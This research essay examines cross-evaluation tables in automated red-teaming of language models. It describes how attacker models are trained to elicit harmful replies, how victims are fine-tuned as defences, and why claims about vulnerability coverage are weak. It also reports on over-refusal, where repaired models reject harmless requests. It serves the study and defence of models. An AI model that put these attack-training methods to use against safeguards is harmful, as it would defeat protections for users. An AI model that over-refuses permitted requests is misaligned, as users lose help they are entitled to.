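# Cross-evaluation tables as a measure of how completely vulnerabilities have been covered

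## How a cross-evaluation table is built and read

Red-teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it behave harmfully, so that its developers can fix the fault. People first did this by hand. In automated red-teaming, a second language model, the attacker, writes the prompts, and the model under attack, the victim, answers them. A classifier then reads each prompt and reply and estimates the probability that the reply is harmful. A common choice is Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, with any probability above 0.5 counting as a success for the attacker. The share of an attacker's prompts that succeed is its attack success rate. Some papers report the defence rate instead, which is 100% minus the attack success rate.

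To fix the vulnerabilities the attacker found, researchers pair each of its prompts with a refusal and fine-tune the victim on the pairs, which means training it briefly on this new data. The fine-tuned copy is a defence, named after the attacker whose prompts were used to train it.

A cross-evaluation table shows how often each of several attackers succeeds against each of several defences, with one row per attacker and one column per defence. Researchers who propose a new attacker use these tables to argue that it has found more of the victim's failure modes than rival attackers have. A failure mode here is a class of inputs on which the victim fails for the same reason, so one repair would fix all of those failures.

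### Why success rates were not enough

The usual way to train an attacker is reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a prompt, the classifier's score for the victim's reply comes back as a reward, and training makes highly rewarded prompts more likely. The reward does not depend on variety. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* that most such algorithms concentrate probability on the best-scoring outputs, often until the attacker repeats a single prompt. Their clearest case is REINFORCE, one of the oldest and simplest of these algorithms. Its prompts were almost identical and had a success rate of 98.45% against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. Prompts from the same attacker had a success rate of 0.00% against nine of ten other models.

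Loss of variety is still a problem in recent attackers. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker three times, rewarding only success, and measured how much its attacks for the same harmful request differed. Two of the runs grew more varied at first. By the end, the spread in every run had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value, while the success rate against the original victim had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. *CoFiBreak* (2026) warns that an attacker can score very well with near-duplicates, and that safety training built on them then neglects the model's other failures. OpenAI trains its automated red-teamer on the scale of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) still lists among its requirements that an attacker should not collapse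 into one style.

It would be too quick to blame the objective alone. Attackers usually pay a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, and Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write out what the best possible attacker would then look like. It would produce a prompt $x$ with probability

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta},$$

where $r(x)$ is the expected score of the victim's reply, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of the prompt under a reference language model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Take two equally natural prompts with scores of 0.95 and 0.80. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yun and colleagues use, the better prompt should turn up about 4.5 times as often as the other. That is still a fairly mixed attacker. (At $\beta = 0.01$ the ratio would be over three million.) Attackers in practice end up much narrower than the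 formula allows, because once training has hit on prompts that work, it has little reason to look anywhere else.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are trained to sample from the distribution in the formula rather than to maximize reward. Lee and colleagues applied them to red-teaming, where they help. But the sample prompts that Yun and colleagues print from a GFlowNet attacker are all attempts to find out where somebody lives, even though the attacker scored fairly well on the standard measure of variety.

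That standard measure turns each prompt into a vector representing its meaning and takes the average distance between vectors. Yun and colleagues instead compare the hazard categories that prompts fall into. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles and reports the share of the 154 squares that an attacker fills. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, group successful prompts into clusters and count the clusters, which they call unique attacks. All of these measures depend on a prior decision about what makes two prompts different, and that decision can change the result greatly. When Kwon and colleagues tried three clustering methods on the 79 successful prompts of one attacker, two methods each produced 78 clusters and the third produced 8.

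A cross-evaluation table avoids this problem by grouping attacks according to how training on them changes the victim model's behavior. If training the victim on one attacker's prompts also stops another attacker's prompts, the two sets of prompts have something in common, regardless of how similar their vectors are.

### The procedure

The recipe is short:

1. Train each attacker against the untouched victim.
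2. Have each attacker write a fixed number of prompts. Yun and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues both use 1,024.
3. Pair the prompts with refusals.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the victim on each attacker's pairs, so that six attackers yield six defences.
5. Run every attacker against every defence, and let the classifier count the successes.

The attackers are trained on the original victim and get no further training before they are tested against the defences. Each cell therefore measures how much of an attacker's existing repertoire still works against a repaired model. The table does not measure how well the attacker would do if it could train against the repaired model and try again.

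Lee and colleagues already used this approach in 2024, with six methods, 1,024 prompts from each, and six fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2b-it, and showed the results in a chart. The copy trained on prompts from their own method was the most resistant to the other reinforcement-learning attackers, and none of the other copies could defend against that method. They took this as evidence that diverse prompts matter for safety training.

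### Two studies

Of the two experiments, *Active Attacks* has more cells. The method it proposes repairs the victim during the search. Every 1,000 steps of a 5,000-step training run, the researchers fine-tune the victim to refuse all the attacks found so far and reset the attacker to its starting state. The earlier prompts then stop earning a reward, which pushes the attacker towards faults it has not yet exploited.

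Yun and colleagues compare this with five other attackers. One is a model that sees five harmful requests and writes another (in-context learning), and one is trained to imitate two public collections of harmful requests, SafetyDataset and AdvBench (supervised fine-tuning). The other three are REINFORCE; PPO, a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a bonus for novelty; and the plain GFlowNet. All the reinforcement-learning attackers got the same number of queries to the classifier. The victims were four open models of between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. There are 36 cells for each victim and 144 in all, not counting the line for the untouched victim. The team repeated everything with three random seeds.

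The full grid is in an appendix. It lists defence rates, with defences down the side and attackers across the top, so comparing it with other tables requires swapping the rows and columns and subtracting each number from 100. For the Qwen victim, the GFlowNet defence has a rate of 68.72% against Active Attacks, which converts to an attack success rate of 31.28%. The abstract contrasts this with the 0.07% success rate of GFlowNet attacks against the Active Attacks defence.

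Kwon and colleagues also use the GFlowNet attacker but change how it trains. The ordinary version has to estimate a normalising constant (the sum of the rewards over all possible prompts), and a bad estimate makes training unstable. Their version, S-GFN, compares prompts in pairs so that the constant cancels out. They tested it on a single victim, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in three trials. Their table has nine attackers but only four defences, so only four methods can be tested against each other in both roles. They call the test the "Cross Attack framework" and describe it as verifying "offensive transferability and defensive coverage", which makes coverage part of the test's definition before there are any results.

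Their four attackers were not all prepared in the same way, which affects how the numbers should be read. Only GFN (the study's abbreviation for the plain GFlowNet) and S-GFN learned by attacking this particular victim. Jailbreak-R1 is an 8-billion-parameter attacker that its developers trained on other models, and Kwon and colleagues used the published version unchanged to avoid retraining it. Rainbow Teaming does not train an attacker. It takes prompts from a pool and has frozen language models rewrite them to fill a grid of topics and styles.

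The defences also differ in how many distinct prompts they were built from. When an attacker had few successes, Kwon and colleagues copied its successful prompts until there were about 900. In one count Jailbreak-R1 had 79 successes, so its defence was presumably built from some 80 distinct prompts, each repeated about eleven times. S-GFN had 976 successes in the same count. The Jailbreak-R1 defence might well be weaker for that reason alone, although one could argue that supplying many working prompts is part of an attacker's purpose.

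Every defence was also trained on SafetyDataset and AdvBench, in addition to the prompts from its own attacker. The table has no column for a defence trained on those two collections alone, so it doesn't show how much of the protection comes from them. The grid in *Active Attacks* allows a rough estimate because it includes a defence built from the attacker that imitates the same two collections. Averaged over the four victims, that defence cut the plain GFlowNet's success rate from 96.55% to 74.37%. The shared material therefore probably provides some of the protection in every column, but nowhere near all of it.

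Only the red-teaming papers use the grid to grade attackers. Two other recent papers on language models use similar grids to test how well a defence generalises. *BASIS* (2026) concerns prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. It has a 6 by 6 matrix of detectors, each trained on one type of injection and tested on all six. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard that stores past attacks in a memory, and checks whether a memory filled from one attack helps against another. Work on image classifiers has comparable grids, with a classifier trained against one kind of distortion and tested on others.

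### Reading the numbers

Here is the square part of the table in *Stable-GFlowNet*, with the untouched victim as an extra column. The entries are attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three trials.

| Attacker | Untouched victim | GFN defence | Jailbreak-R1 defence | Rainbow Teaming defence | S-GFN defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFN | 93.75 | 4.69 | 19.86 | 64.13 | 0.03 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36 | 2.96 | 0.26 | 4.82 | 0.55 |
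| Rainbow Teaming | 66.11 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| S-GFN | 92.55 | 22.53 | 56.25 | 83.24 | 0.75 |

A row shows how one attacker performs against each defence. S-GFN succeeds with 92.55% of its prompts on the untouched victim, and with 83.24% after the victim has been trained to refuse the attacks Rainbow Teaming found. Only S-GFN's own defence stops it. PPO has a row in the full table but no defence of its own. Its success rate on the untouched victim is 91.70%, too close to S-GFN's to tell the two attackers apart. But PPO found an average of only three unique attacks, and no defence let through more than 0.03% of its prompts.

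Each column holds the defence fixed and shows how often each attack method gets past it. Every entry in the S-GFN column is below 1%. Most attacks from GFN and S-GFN succeed against the Rainbow Teaming defence.

Low numbers in a column may also mean that the victim has learned to refuse everything. Both teams checked for this. Kwon and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, went from 60.4% before fine-tuning to between 60.1% and 60.2% after it. Yun and colleagues found that the Active Attacks defence caused no loss on five of six general tests and a slight loss on the other. These results rule out severe damage to the model's general abilities, but they are much weaker evidence about how it handles harmless requests that sound alarming, because exams contain few of those. Choi and colleagues test this by pairing each harmful request with a benign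 twin, and some of the guards they compared rejected as many as 85% of the benign requests. A victim tuned to refuse could have the same fault and still do well on MMLU.

Each diagonal cell pairs an attacker with the defence made from its own prompts. These cells mostly check that the fine-tuning worked, and one would expect each to be the lowest in its row. This holds for Jailbreak-R1 and S-GFN. GFN, however, succeeds more often against its own defence (4.69%) than against the S-GFN defence (0.03%). Rainbow Teaming also succeeds more often against its own defence than against any other, though the differences are about 15 prompts in 1,024 and may not mean much. A defence can evidently block an attacker more thoroughly than the one made from that attacker's own prompts, which makes it hard to read each cell as a simple overlap between two sets of discoveries.

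Each off-diagonal cell pairs an attacker with a defence built from another attacker's prompts. A high number means that most of the attacker's prompts still work despite that defence. A low number is harder to interpret, because the attacker may have rarely succeeded even before the defence. The table should therefore also include each attacker's success rate on the original victim. Dividing a cell by this rate gives the share of the attacker's success that remains, which can change the ranking. Against the GFN defence, S-GFN scores 22.53% and Jailbreak-R1 scores 2.96%, but S-GFN keeps only 24% of its original success rate, while Jailbreak-R1 keeps 40%.

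The surviving share depends on the success rate against the untouched victim, and one of those rates looks wrong. The table gives Rainbow Teaming 66.11%, but the text of the same paper describes its absolute success rate as low, and the clustering comparison counts 38 successful prompts in 1,024, or 3.7%. The rest of the row also suggests an error. In each defence column, Rainbow Teaming's success rate is exactly its number of unique attacks divided by 1,024, so practically every success was its own cluster. On the untouched victim it had 33 unique attacks, which fits 38 successes much better than the 677 implied by 66.11%. If the true figure is 3.7%, Rainbow Teaming keeps about 9% of its success against the GFN defence. With the printed figure, it keeps 0.5%. The rates in the table are also means over trials that varied, and the standard deviation for GFN against the Rainbow Teaming defence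 is 29 percentage points.

Kwon and colleagues draw their conclusion mainly from two mirrored cells, S-GFN against the GFN defence (22.53%) and GFN against the S-GFN defence (0.03%). They call this a "significant performance asymmetry" and infer that S-GFN "identifies a more comprehensive set of attacks", which leads to a defence that generalises further. They suggest that Jailbreak-R1 does poorly against the S-GFN defence because the attack modes S-GFN found are broad enough to include many other attacks. They say Rainbow Teaming does poorly everywhere because it cannot leave its fixed grid of topics and styles. Yun and colleagues are a little more careful about their own mirrored pair. They conclude from it that their method yields a more robust attacker and better material for safety training, but they also credit the method in their abstract with wide coverage of the possible attacks.

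If GFN had already found the faults that S-GFN exploits, a victim trained on GFN's prompts would have learned to refuse S-GFN's. It did not, so GFN must have missed some of those faults. GFN's prompts almost never succeed against a victim trained on S-GFN's prompts, so S-GFN must have found nearly all the faults that GFN found.

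## What coverage means and what one cell can show about it

The inference from those two cells compares S-GFN with GFN. Coverage is the share of the victim's vulnerability set that an attacker has found, where the set includes all the victim's failure modes, whether or not anyone has found them. An attacker can find far more failure modes than its rival and still have found only a small share of the set.

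### Three meanings of coverage

The simplest way to measure coverage is to count the failure modes reached. If a victim has ten failure modes and an attacker's prompts have reached four, coverage is 40%.

Counting treats a fault that users run into daily the same as one that comes up once a year. A developer may prefer to weight each mode by its share of the harmful exchanges that would occur in real use, and add up the weights of the modes reached. If four of the ten modes account for 95% of those exchanges, an attacker that reaches only these four has coverage of 95% by weight and 40% by count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers must state what counts as success, under what conditions the attacker works, and how often each harmful request is supposed to come up before an attack success rate measures anything definite.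 The weights have to come from outside the experiment, because the attackers in a cross-evaluation table choose their own prompts and there is no particular reason to expect users to share their habits.

Coverage can also mean the share of a written list of hazards. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, recommends drawing up such a list before red-teaming starts, with a minimum number of test items for each category. According to the chapter, a team without a list can't know what fraction of the possible attacks it has covered. Yun and colleagues report attacks in 6 of the 11 hazard categories of their judge, Llama Guard 2. Kwon and colleagues count 7 categories each for S-GFN and Jailbreak-R1, so the two attackers tie by this measure. In the cross-evaluation table, however, more than half of S-GFN's prompts get past the Jailbreak-R1 defence, while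 almost none of Jailbreak-R1's prompts get past the S-GFN defence. The categories are very broad (violent crime runs from animal abuse to terrorism), and a single prompt is enough for one to count as covered.

Of these three quantities, the table could only provide evidence about the count. Its cells contain no information about hazard categories or real users, but they do depend on whether one attacker's prompts land in modes that training on another attacker's data left vulnerable. A small model makes it easiest to see how much we can infer about the count from this.

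### A model of one cell

Suppose attacker $i$ writes a prompt belonging to failure mode $m$ with probability $p_i(m)$, and a prompt of that mode works on the untouched victim with probability $s(m)$. Training the victim on attacker $j$'s prompts closes a set of modes $K_j$, and prompts from a closed mode never work again. The success rate of attacker $i$ against defence $j$ is then

$$a_{ij} = \sum_{m \notin K_j} p_i(m)\, s(m).$$

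For the untouched victim no modes are closed and the sum runs over all of them.

In this example, the victim has ten modes and every prompt works, so $s(m) = 1$ for every mode. Attacker A spreads its prompts evenly over modes 1 to 4, and attacker B over modes 1 to 8. Training on one attacker's prompts closes exactly the modes that attacker visited.

| Attacker | Untouched victim | A's defence | B's defence |
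|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Half of B's prompts fall in modes 5 to 8, which A's defence leaves open. All of A's prompts fall in modes that B's defence has closed. Coverage by count is 40% for A and 80% for B, and the table ranks them correctly.

If the victim has 90 more modes that neither attacker ever visits, every cell keeps its value, because $p_A(m)$ and $p_B(m)$ are zero for those modes and they add nothing to any sum. Coverage falls to 4% for A's defence and 8% for B's, and B's defence still has a perfect column even though 92 modes are open.

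The ratio of 2 to 1 survives, which might suggest that the table at least measures relative coverage. It does not do that either. Let B spend half its prompts on modes 1 to 4 and the other half on mode 5 alone. The four cells are the same as before, but B has now found five modes to A's four. One extra mode could produce the 50%, and so could four or four hundred, because the cell adds up probabilities and pays no attention to how many modes they come from. (Real attackers also differ in how often their prompts work within the same mode, which the model hides by giving both the same $s(m)$.)

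The model does license two statements. A positive cell means that B reached at least one mode that A's defence leaves open, and a zero means that B's defence has closed every mode in which A's prompts work. To get from there to a claim about coverage takes four premises:

1. The prompts in the test represent what the attacker can find.
2. Fine-tuning on those prompts closes the modes they belong to and no others.
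3. The judge is right about which replies are harmful.
4. The attackers together reach the whole vulnerability set.

### The sample of prompts

A mode that an attacker visits once in a thousand prompts has a 36% chance of never appearing in a sample of 1,024. Yun and colleagues also cap prompts at a length of 20, presumably counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and Kwon and colleagues say that attacks over several turns of conversation still need testing. The same methods might find a good deal more with larger samples, longer prompts and more turns.

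One can reply that coverage is a property of a set of attacks. The developer will train on these prompts, so it is fair to ask which vulnerabilities they reached. This reply works as long as the conclusion is limited to the 1,024 prompts and does not extend to the method that generated them.

As a rough check, suppose an attacker spread its prompts evenly over a thousand modes and training closed only the modes in the sample. About 36% of its new prompts would fall in modes missing from the training data, so it would keep about 36% of its success against the defence trained on its own prompts. S-GFN keeps less than 1%. If the test used fresh prompts, then either S-GFN's attacks fall into far fewer than a thousand modes, or fine-tuning closes modes that were absent from the training data.

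### What fine-tuning closes

Fine-tuning can do less or more than the second premise requires. If it does less, B's success against A's defence may come from faults that A also found but training did not close. GFN's 4.69% success rate against its own defence comes from such faults. If fine-tuning does more, a defence also blocks faults its attacker never found, which makes that attacker's coverage look larger than it is. In the ten-mode example, suppose A visits only modes 1 to 4 and B only modes 5 to 8, so that each covers 40%. Suppose also that training on B's prompts closes modes 1 to 4 as well, but training on A's prompts closes only the modes A visited. A then scores 0% against B's defence and B scores 100% against A's, which is the most lopsided result possible even though their coverage is equal.

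The full grid from Yun and colleagues contains a clear case of repair spreading beyond what the attacker found. Their in-context learning attacker rarely succeeds, with only about 18 of its 1,024 prompts working against the untouched Llama victim. Yet training the victim on all of the attacker's prompts cuts the success rate of PPO with a novelty bonus from 93.29% to 2.67%. The training paired about a thousand harmful requests with refusals, and although the victim was already refusing most of them, this probably made it readier to refuse requests like PPO's. That seems likelier than the attacker having found, with 18 successes, practically everything PPO found.

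The size of this effect depends heavily on the victim model. With Mistral, the same recipe lowered PPO's success rate from 99.97% to 60.84%. With Qwen and Gemma, it changed PPO's success rate by less than half a percentage point. Even with Llama, the effect was uneven across attack methods, since the plain GFlowNet's success rate fell only from 98.63% to 71.61%.

Yun and colleagues also used prompts found by attacking the small Qwen model to train other models. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the GFlowNet's prompts had an average defence rate of 99.71% against the whole set of attackers, while Llama-3.2-3B trained on the same prompts reached only 56.15%. Some of the gap may have existed before training, but the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 64.45% when trained on in-context learning prompts, so most of its resistance came from the GFlowNet data. The smaller model benefited very little from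 the GFlowNet data, as it reached 51.27% with in-context learning prompts.

Coverage also depends on the method of repair. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained five models on 30 examples each, 15 harmful and 15 benign. The harmful examples came from three types of attack, and the test used 2,115 new prompts from nine types, six of them absent from training. Before training, the models rejected about 71% of the attacks on average. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 96.14%. The team's own method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and rescales the output of selected attention heads (the components that relate each word to earlier ones), raised it to 96.58%. An earlier head-scaling method, ASGuard, averaged about 79% with the same 30 examples.

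Fifteen harmful prompts can be enough to block nearly everything in a test with nine kinds of attack, and the choice of repair can change the result by 17 percentage points when the data stay fixed. But *Steering Beyond the Support* reports that defences that adjust a model's internal activations often fail on attacks outside the fixed set used to fit them. A column in a cross-evaluation table therefore depends on the victim and the repair as well as on what the attacker discovered. Both main experiments use one repair recipe throughout, which keeps the comparison fair but cannot separate these contributions.

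A failure mode can be defined as a class of inputs that one repair would fix, provided the repaired model still answers harmless requests. Attacks that look quite different may then belong to a single mode, because they may work by the same internal route, for example by making a harmful request register as less harmful. In that case the spreading is not an error, and this is the one good defense left for the coverage reading. Without the condition about harmless requests, a repair that made the model refuse everything would put all the victim's faults in one mode, and any attacker with a single working prompt would have 100% coverage.

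### Over-refusal

A defence that refuses everything gets a perfect column, but this is the extreme form of over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Training a model to reject more harmful prompts can also make it reject more harmless requests like this one.

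In the experiment by Obidov and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning reached its 96.14% rejection rate on unseen attacks by over-refusing. The five models answered about 99% of benign requests before training on 30 examples and 24.64% afterward. The head-scaling method rejected as many attacks and still answered 97.68% of the benign requests, so resisting unseen attacks does not require over-refusal.

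Neither of the two main cross-evaluation experiments measures over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. Yun and colleagues use six benchmarks, and none of them tests for it: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (exam knowledge), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Five are normally multiple-choice, and evaluators usually score such tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers. A model can pass a test scored this way without writing a reply, so it has no opportunity to refuse.

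MMLU scores can hold steady while a model refuses many more harmless requests, so Kwon and colleagues are wrong to take their stable scores as evidence that the defences do not simply refuse every request. When Obidov and colleagues applied ASGuard to OpenChat-3.5 with 120 examples, the MMLU score went from 63.53 to 63.82, but refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful rose from 4.0% to 35.6%, and the share of ordinary requests that the model answered fell from 99.4% to 70.8%. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), on methods that steer a model while it runs, reports that refusals of harmless prompts rose by 10 to 18 percentage points with little or no loss on MMLU and GSM8K. Benchmark scores can also hold steady when false refusals fall. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers altered the refusals in safety-training data to reduce false refusals, and scores on six general benchmarks,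 four of which Yun and colleagues also use, hardly changed.

Some of the attack data may teach over-refusal directly. Among the prompts that Yun and colleagues print as attacks is an ordinary medical question about the treatment of choice for tetanus, to which the victim began to explain the use of an antitoxin. Llama Guard 2 counts specialised medical advice as a hazard, which is presumably why the question earned a reward. The lists for other victims include a request to research the laws against assault in Spain and a request for help in keeping other people off one's own network. Training the victim to refuse prompts like these makes it less useful, and the table counts a fault repaired. (The tetanus question is also the only printed example for its hazard category, one of the six credited to Active Attacks on the Qwen victim.)

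Testing whether a defence also refuses harmless requests is easy, because there are ready-made collections of requests that sound alarming but are harmless. OR-Bench has 80,000 such prompts in ten categories, and *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) builds on it to study refusals in criminal law. Stanford AIMS Lab compares a red-team evaluation to a medical test, which has to be judged both on how often it misses the disease and on how often it gives healthy people a false alarm. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports both attack success and excess refusals for its defences. A cross-evaluation table would need one more row, with harmless requests in place of an attacker and each defence's refusal rate in the cells.

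### Repairs that do not add up

The model also assumes that training on A's and B's prompts together closes every mode in $K_A$ and $K_B$. Work on image classifiers gives a reason to doubt this. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one classifier can withstand several kinds of small, malicious changes to its input.

Tramèr and Boneh's theoretical case is a two-class task in which one input feature is closely tied to the right answer and $d$ others are each tied to it very weakly. One adversary can change every feature slightly, which is enough to reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. A second adversary can distribute a fixed total amount of change across the features however it likes. It can flip the strong feature, but it hardly affects the sum of the weak ones, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.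 A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists only the first adversary, and one that relies on the weak features resists only the second. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can get its average error against the two below 50%, the error it would have if it always gave the same answer.

The conflict was milder with real images. Training against several kinds of change at once usually added 5 to 10% in error compared with training against each alone. Some changes were more damaging in combination. For example, an adversary that mixed slight noise with a small rotation did more damage than one that had to choose between them. A model that resists every attack on a list may therefore still be vulnerable to combinations of them.

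It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. An image classifier has to give different answers to different images, whereas a refusal is the right answer to every genuine attack in a red-teaming table. The Active Attacks defence held all six attackers below 3% on all four victims, with no sign that one kind of resistance interfered with another. But a classifier that always gives the same answer gets half the images wrong, while a model that always refuses loses nothing in a cross-evaluation table, because the table contains no harmless requests. If repairs do conflict in language models, the damage may well be in how the models handle harmless requests, which the table doesn't measure.

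### The judge

Chouldechova and colleagues write down how a judge's mistakes distort an attack success rate. If the true rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In their example two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones for the first model, against 76% and 16% for the second. Equal accuracy is therefore no protection. In a cross-evaluation table every column is a different model and every row a different style of attack, so the error rates could differ from cell to cell.

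There is some evidence that they do. Kwon and colleagues tried a second judge, ShieldGemma-9B, on attacks against the untouched victim. GFN's success rate barely changed, from 93.75% to 91.4%, but Jailbreak-R1's fell from 7.36% to 2.6%. Yun and colleagues also cap replies at a length of 30, so their judge is given very little of each reply.

Hand-written collections can also contain requests wrongly labelled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly harmless.

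These errors can distort high cells more than low ones, and the claim that one attacker found faults its rival missed depends on a high cell. If the judge catches only half of the harmful replies, a measured rate of 0.07% still means a true rate of at most 0.14%. But a measured rate of 31% could come from a true rate of 10% if the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags a quarter of the harmless ones.

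A mode with a low score in the table may still be open to an attacker who tries many times. Both teams average the judge's verdicts on five replies to each prompt, so a prompt that draws a harmful reply once in a hundred attempts will almost always count as a failure. Someone who tries it 392 times, the number of attempts in one study that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, has a 98% chance of getting a harmful reply. They also sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once.

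### Modes that nobody visits

The 90 extra modes violate the last premise. Even a large set of attackers can miss faults if the attackers are alike, and those in these tables have a lot in common. In both experiments most of them start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, write single prompts, and learn from a version of Llama Guard. None of them can find a fault that appears only over several turns of conversation, or a harm that the judge does not recognise. Adding another attacker of the same kind would do little to uncover either.

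We can say that one attacker found something its rival missed without this premise, but we need it for any claim about the share of a victim's faults that have been found. Such a claim would also have to draw on something besides the table, such as statistical methods for estimating unseen categories.

Adding an attacker to the table as a new row can reveal gaps in a defence whose column looked complete. In the Mistral grid from Yun and colleagues, five of the six attackers succeed with at most 2.31% of their prompts against the GFlowNet defence. The defence would look almost perfect if the grid left out the sixth, Active Attacks, which succeeds with 31.32%.

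## Asymmetric dominance between two attackers

Active Attacks gets nearly a third of its prompts past the GFlowNet defence on Mistral, but the GFlowNet succeeds with only 0.26% of its own against the Active Attacks defence. This pattern is asymmetric dominance. Attacker A dominates attacker B if A still succeeds against the defence built from B's prompts while B fails against the defence built from A's. (Research on consumer choice uses the same phrase for a decoy, an option that is worse than one alternative in every respect but not worse than another.)

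"Still succeeds" and "fails" need numbers before anyone can apply this. With $a_{ij}$ again as attacker $i$'s success rate against defence $j$, and $a_{i0}$ as its rate on the untouched victim, the surviving share is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{i0}},$$

and A dominates B at levels $h$ and $l$ if $s_{AB} \ge h$ and $s_{BA} \le l$. Neither of the two main studies sets such levels. With $h$ at 20% and $l$ at 1%, both of the pairs they emphasise qualify.

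One attacker does not always dominate the other. If both shares are low, the two attackers have probably found much the same faults, and if both are high, each has found something the other missed.

### The two headline pairs

Yun and colleagues report the contrast between Active Attacks (AA) and the plain GFlowNet (GFN) for the Qwen victim, but their full grid covers both attackers on all four victims. Here are the results, converted to attack success rates in per cent.

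| Victim | AA, untouched victim | GFN, untouched victim | AA against GFN defence | GFN against AA defence | Surviving share of AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.38 | 90.66 | 31.28 | 0.07 | 40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.61 | 98.63 | 23.80 | 0.00 | 28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.04 | 98.31 | 26.17 | 0.65 | 28 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.98 | 98.60 | 31.32 | 0.26 | 32 |

The surviving share of the GFlowNet against the Active Attacks defence is below 1% in every row.

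The abstract of *Active Attacks* reports an improvement "from 0.07% to 31.28%" on Qwen, a relative gain of more than 400 times. The first number is the success rate of GFlowNet prompts against the Active Attacks defence, and the second is the success rate of Active Attacks prompts against the GFlowNet defence. The body of the paper defines the gain as the ratio of these two cells. The same ratio is about 120 for Mistral and 40 for Gemma, and it is undefined for Llama, where the smaller number is zero. The ratio depends almost entirely on the smaller number, which for Qwen amounts to about two prompts in 3,072. The larger number is more useful to report because it varies much less. Between 24% and 31% of the Active Attacks prompts get past the GFlowNet defence on all four victims.

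Kwon and colleagues report a similar pair, 22.53% against 0.03%, where the smaller number represents a single prompt across three trials. The ratio between them is about 750, so by that measure S-GFN would beat GFN more decisively than Active Attacks does, even though fewer of S-GFN's prompts get through.

### The case for containment

Both teams take these results to mean roughly that one attacker found everything its rival did and more. The best argument for this reading uses the diagonal cells as well as the two mirrored ones.

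On Qwen, the GFlowNet succeeds with 0.20% of its prompts against its own defence, so fine-tuning closed the faults it had been exploiting. Active Attacks succeeds with 0.81% against its own defence, so its prompts aren't too hard to train away either. If both kinds of fault can be repaired, the 31.28% success rate of Active Attacks against the GFlowNet's defence must come from faults missing from the GFlowNet's training data. Together with the GFlowNet's 0.07% against the Active Attacks defence, this suggests that Active Attacks finds the GFlowNet's failure modes and some others.

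The result also has the same direction on four victims from four model families, and Kwon and colleagues replicated it with a different attacker and a newer version of the judge.

The S-GFN attacks that survive the GFN defence are also more varied than everything GFN produced, at least by the clustering that Kwon and colleagues use. An average of 43 unique S-GFN attacks get past the defence, while GFN has only about 18 unique attacks against the original victim.

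The way the two stronger attackers work even gives a reason to expect containment. Active Attacks is a plain GFlowNet until the first repair of the victim, and the prompts from that stage go into a common pool with those from the later stages. Yun and colleagues then train one attacker to imitate the whole pool. The GFlowNet prompts they print are all about finding a person's home address. Of the six Active Attacks prompts they print for Qwen, one is about the same subject and the other five fall into five other hazard categories.

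S-GFN searches under looser rules than the GFN baseline, though it has no GFlowNet stage inside it. The baseline multiplies a prompt's reward by the prompt's probability under a reference model, which favours ordinary phrasing. S-GFN instead uses a filter that withholds the reward if the prompt's seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average, so gibberish fails but an unusual name or word can pass. When Kwon and colleagues changed only this part of the standard GFlowNet, the number of unique attacks rose from 14 to 67. Adding the pairwise objective that gives the method its name raised it to 108, and ignoring pairs with nearly equal rewards raised it to 121. S-GFN should still be able to find many of the attacks that the GFN baseline could.

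For Active Attacks, though, this mechanism makes the low cell less informative. Active Attacks keeps the output of a GFlowNet run in its training pool, so the defence it produces should stop GFlowNet prompts. The 0.07% is therefore expected, and it confirms that the pooling worked.

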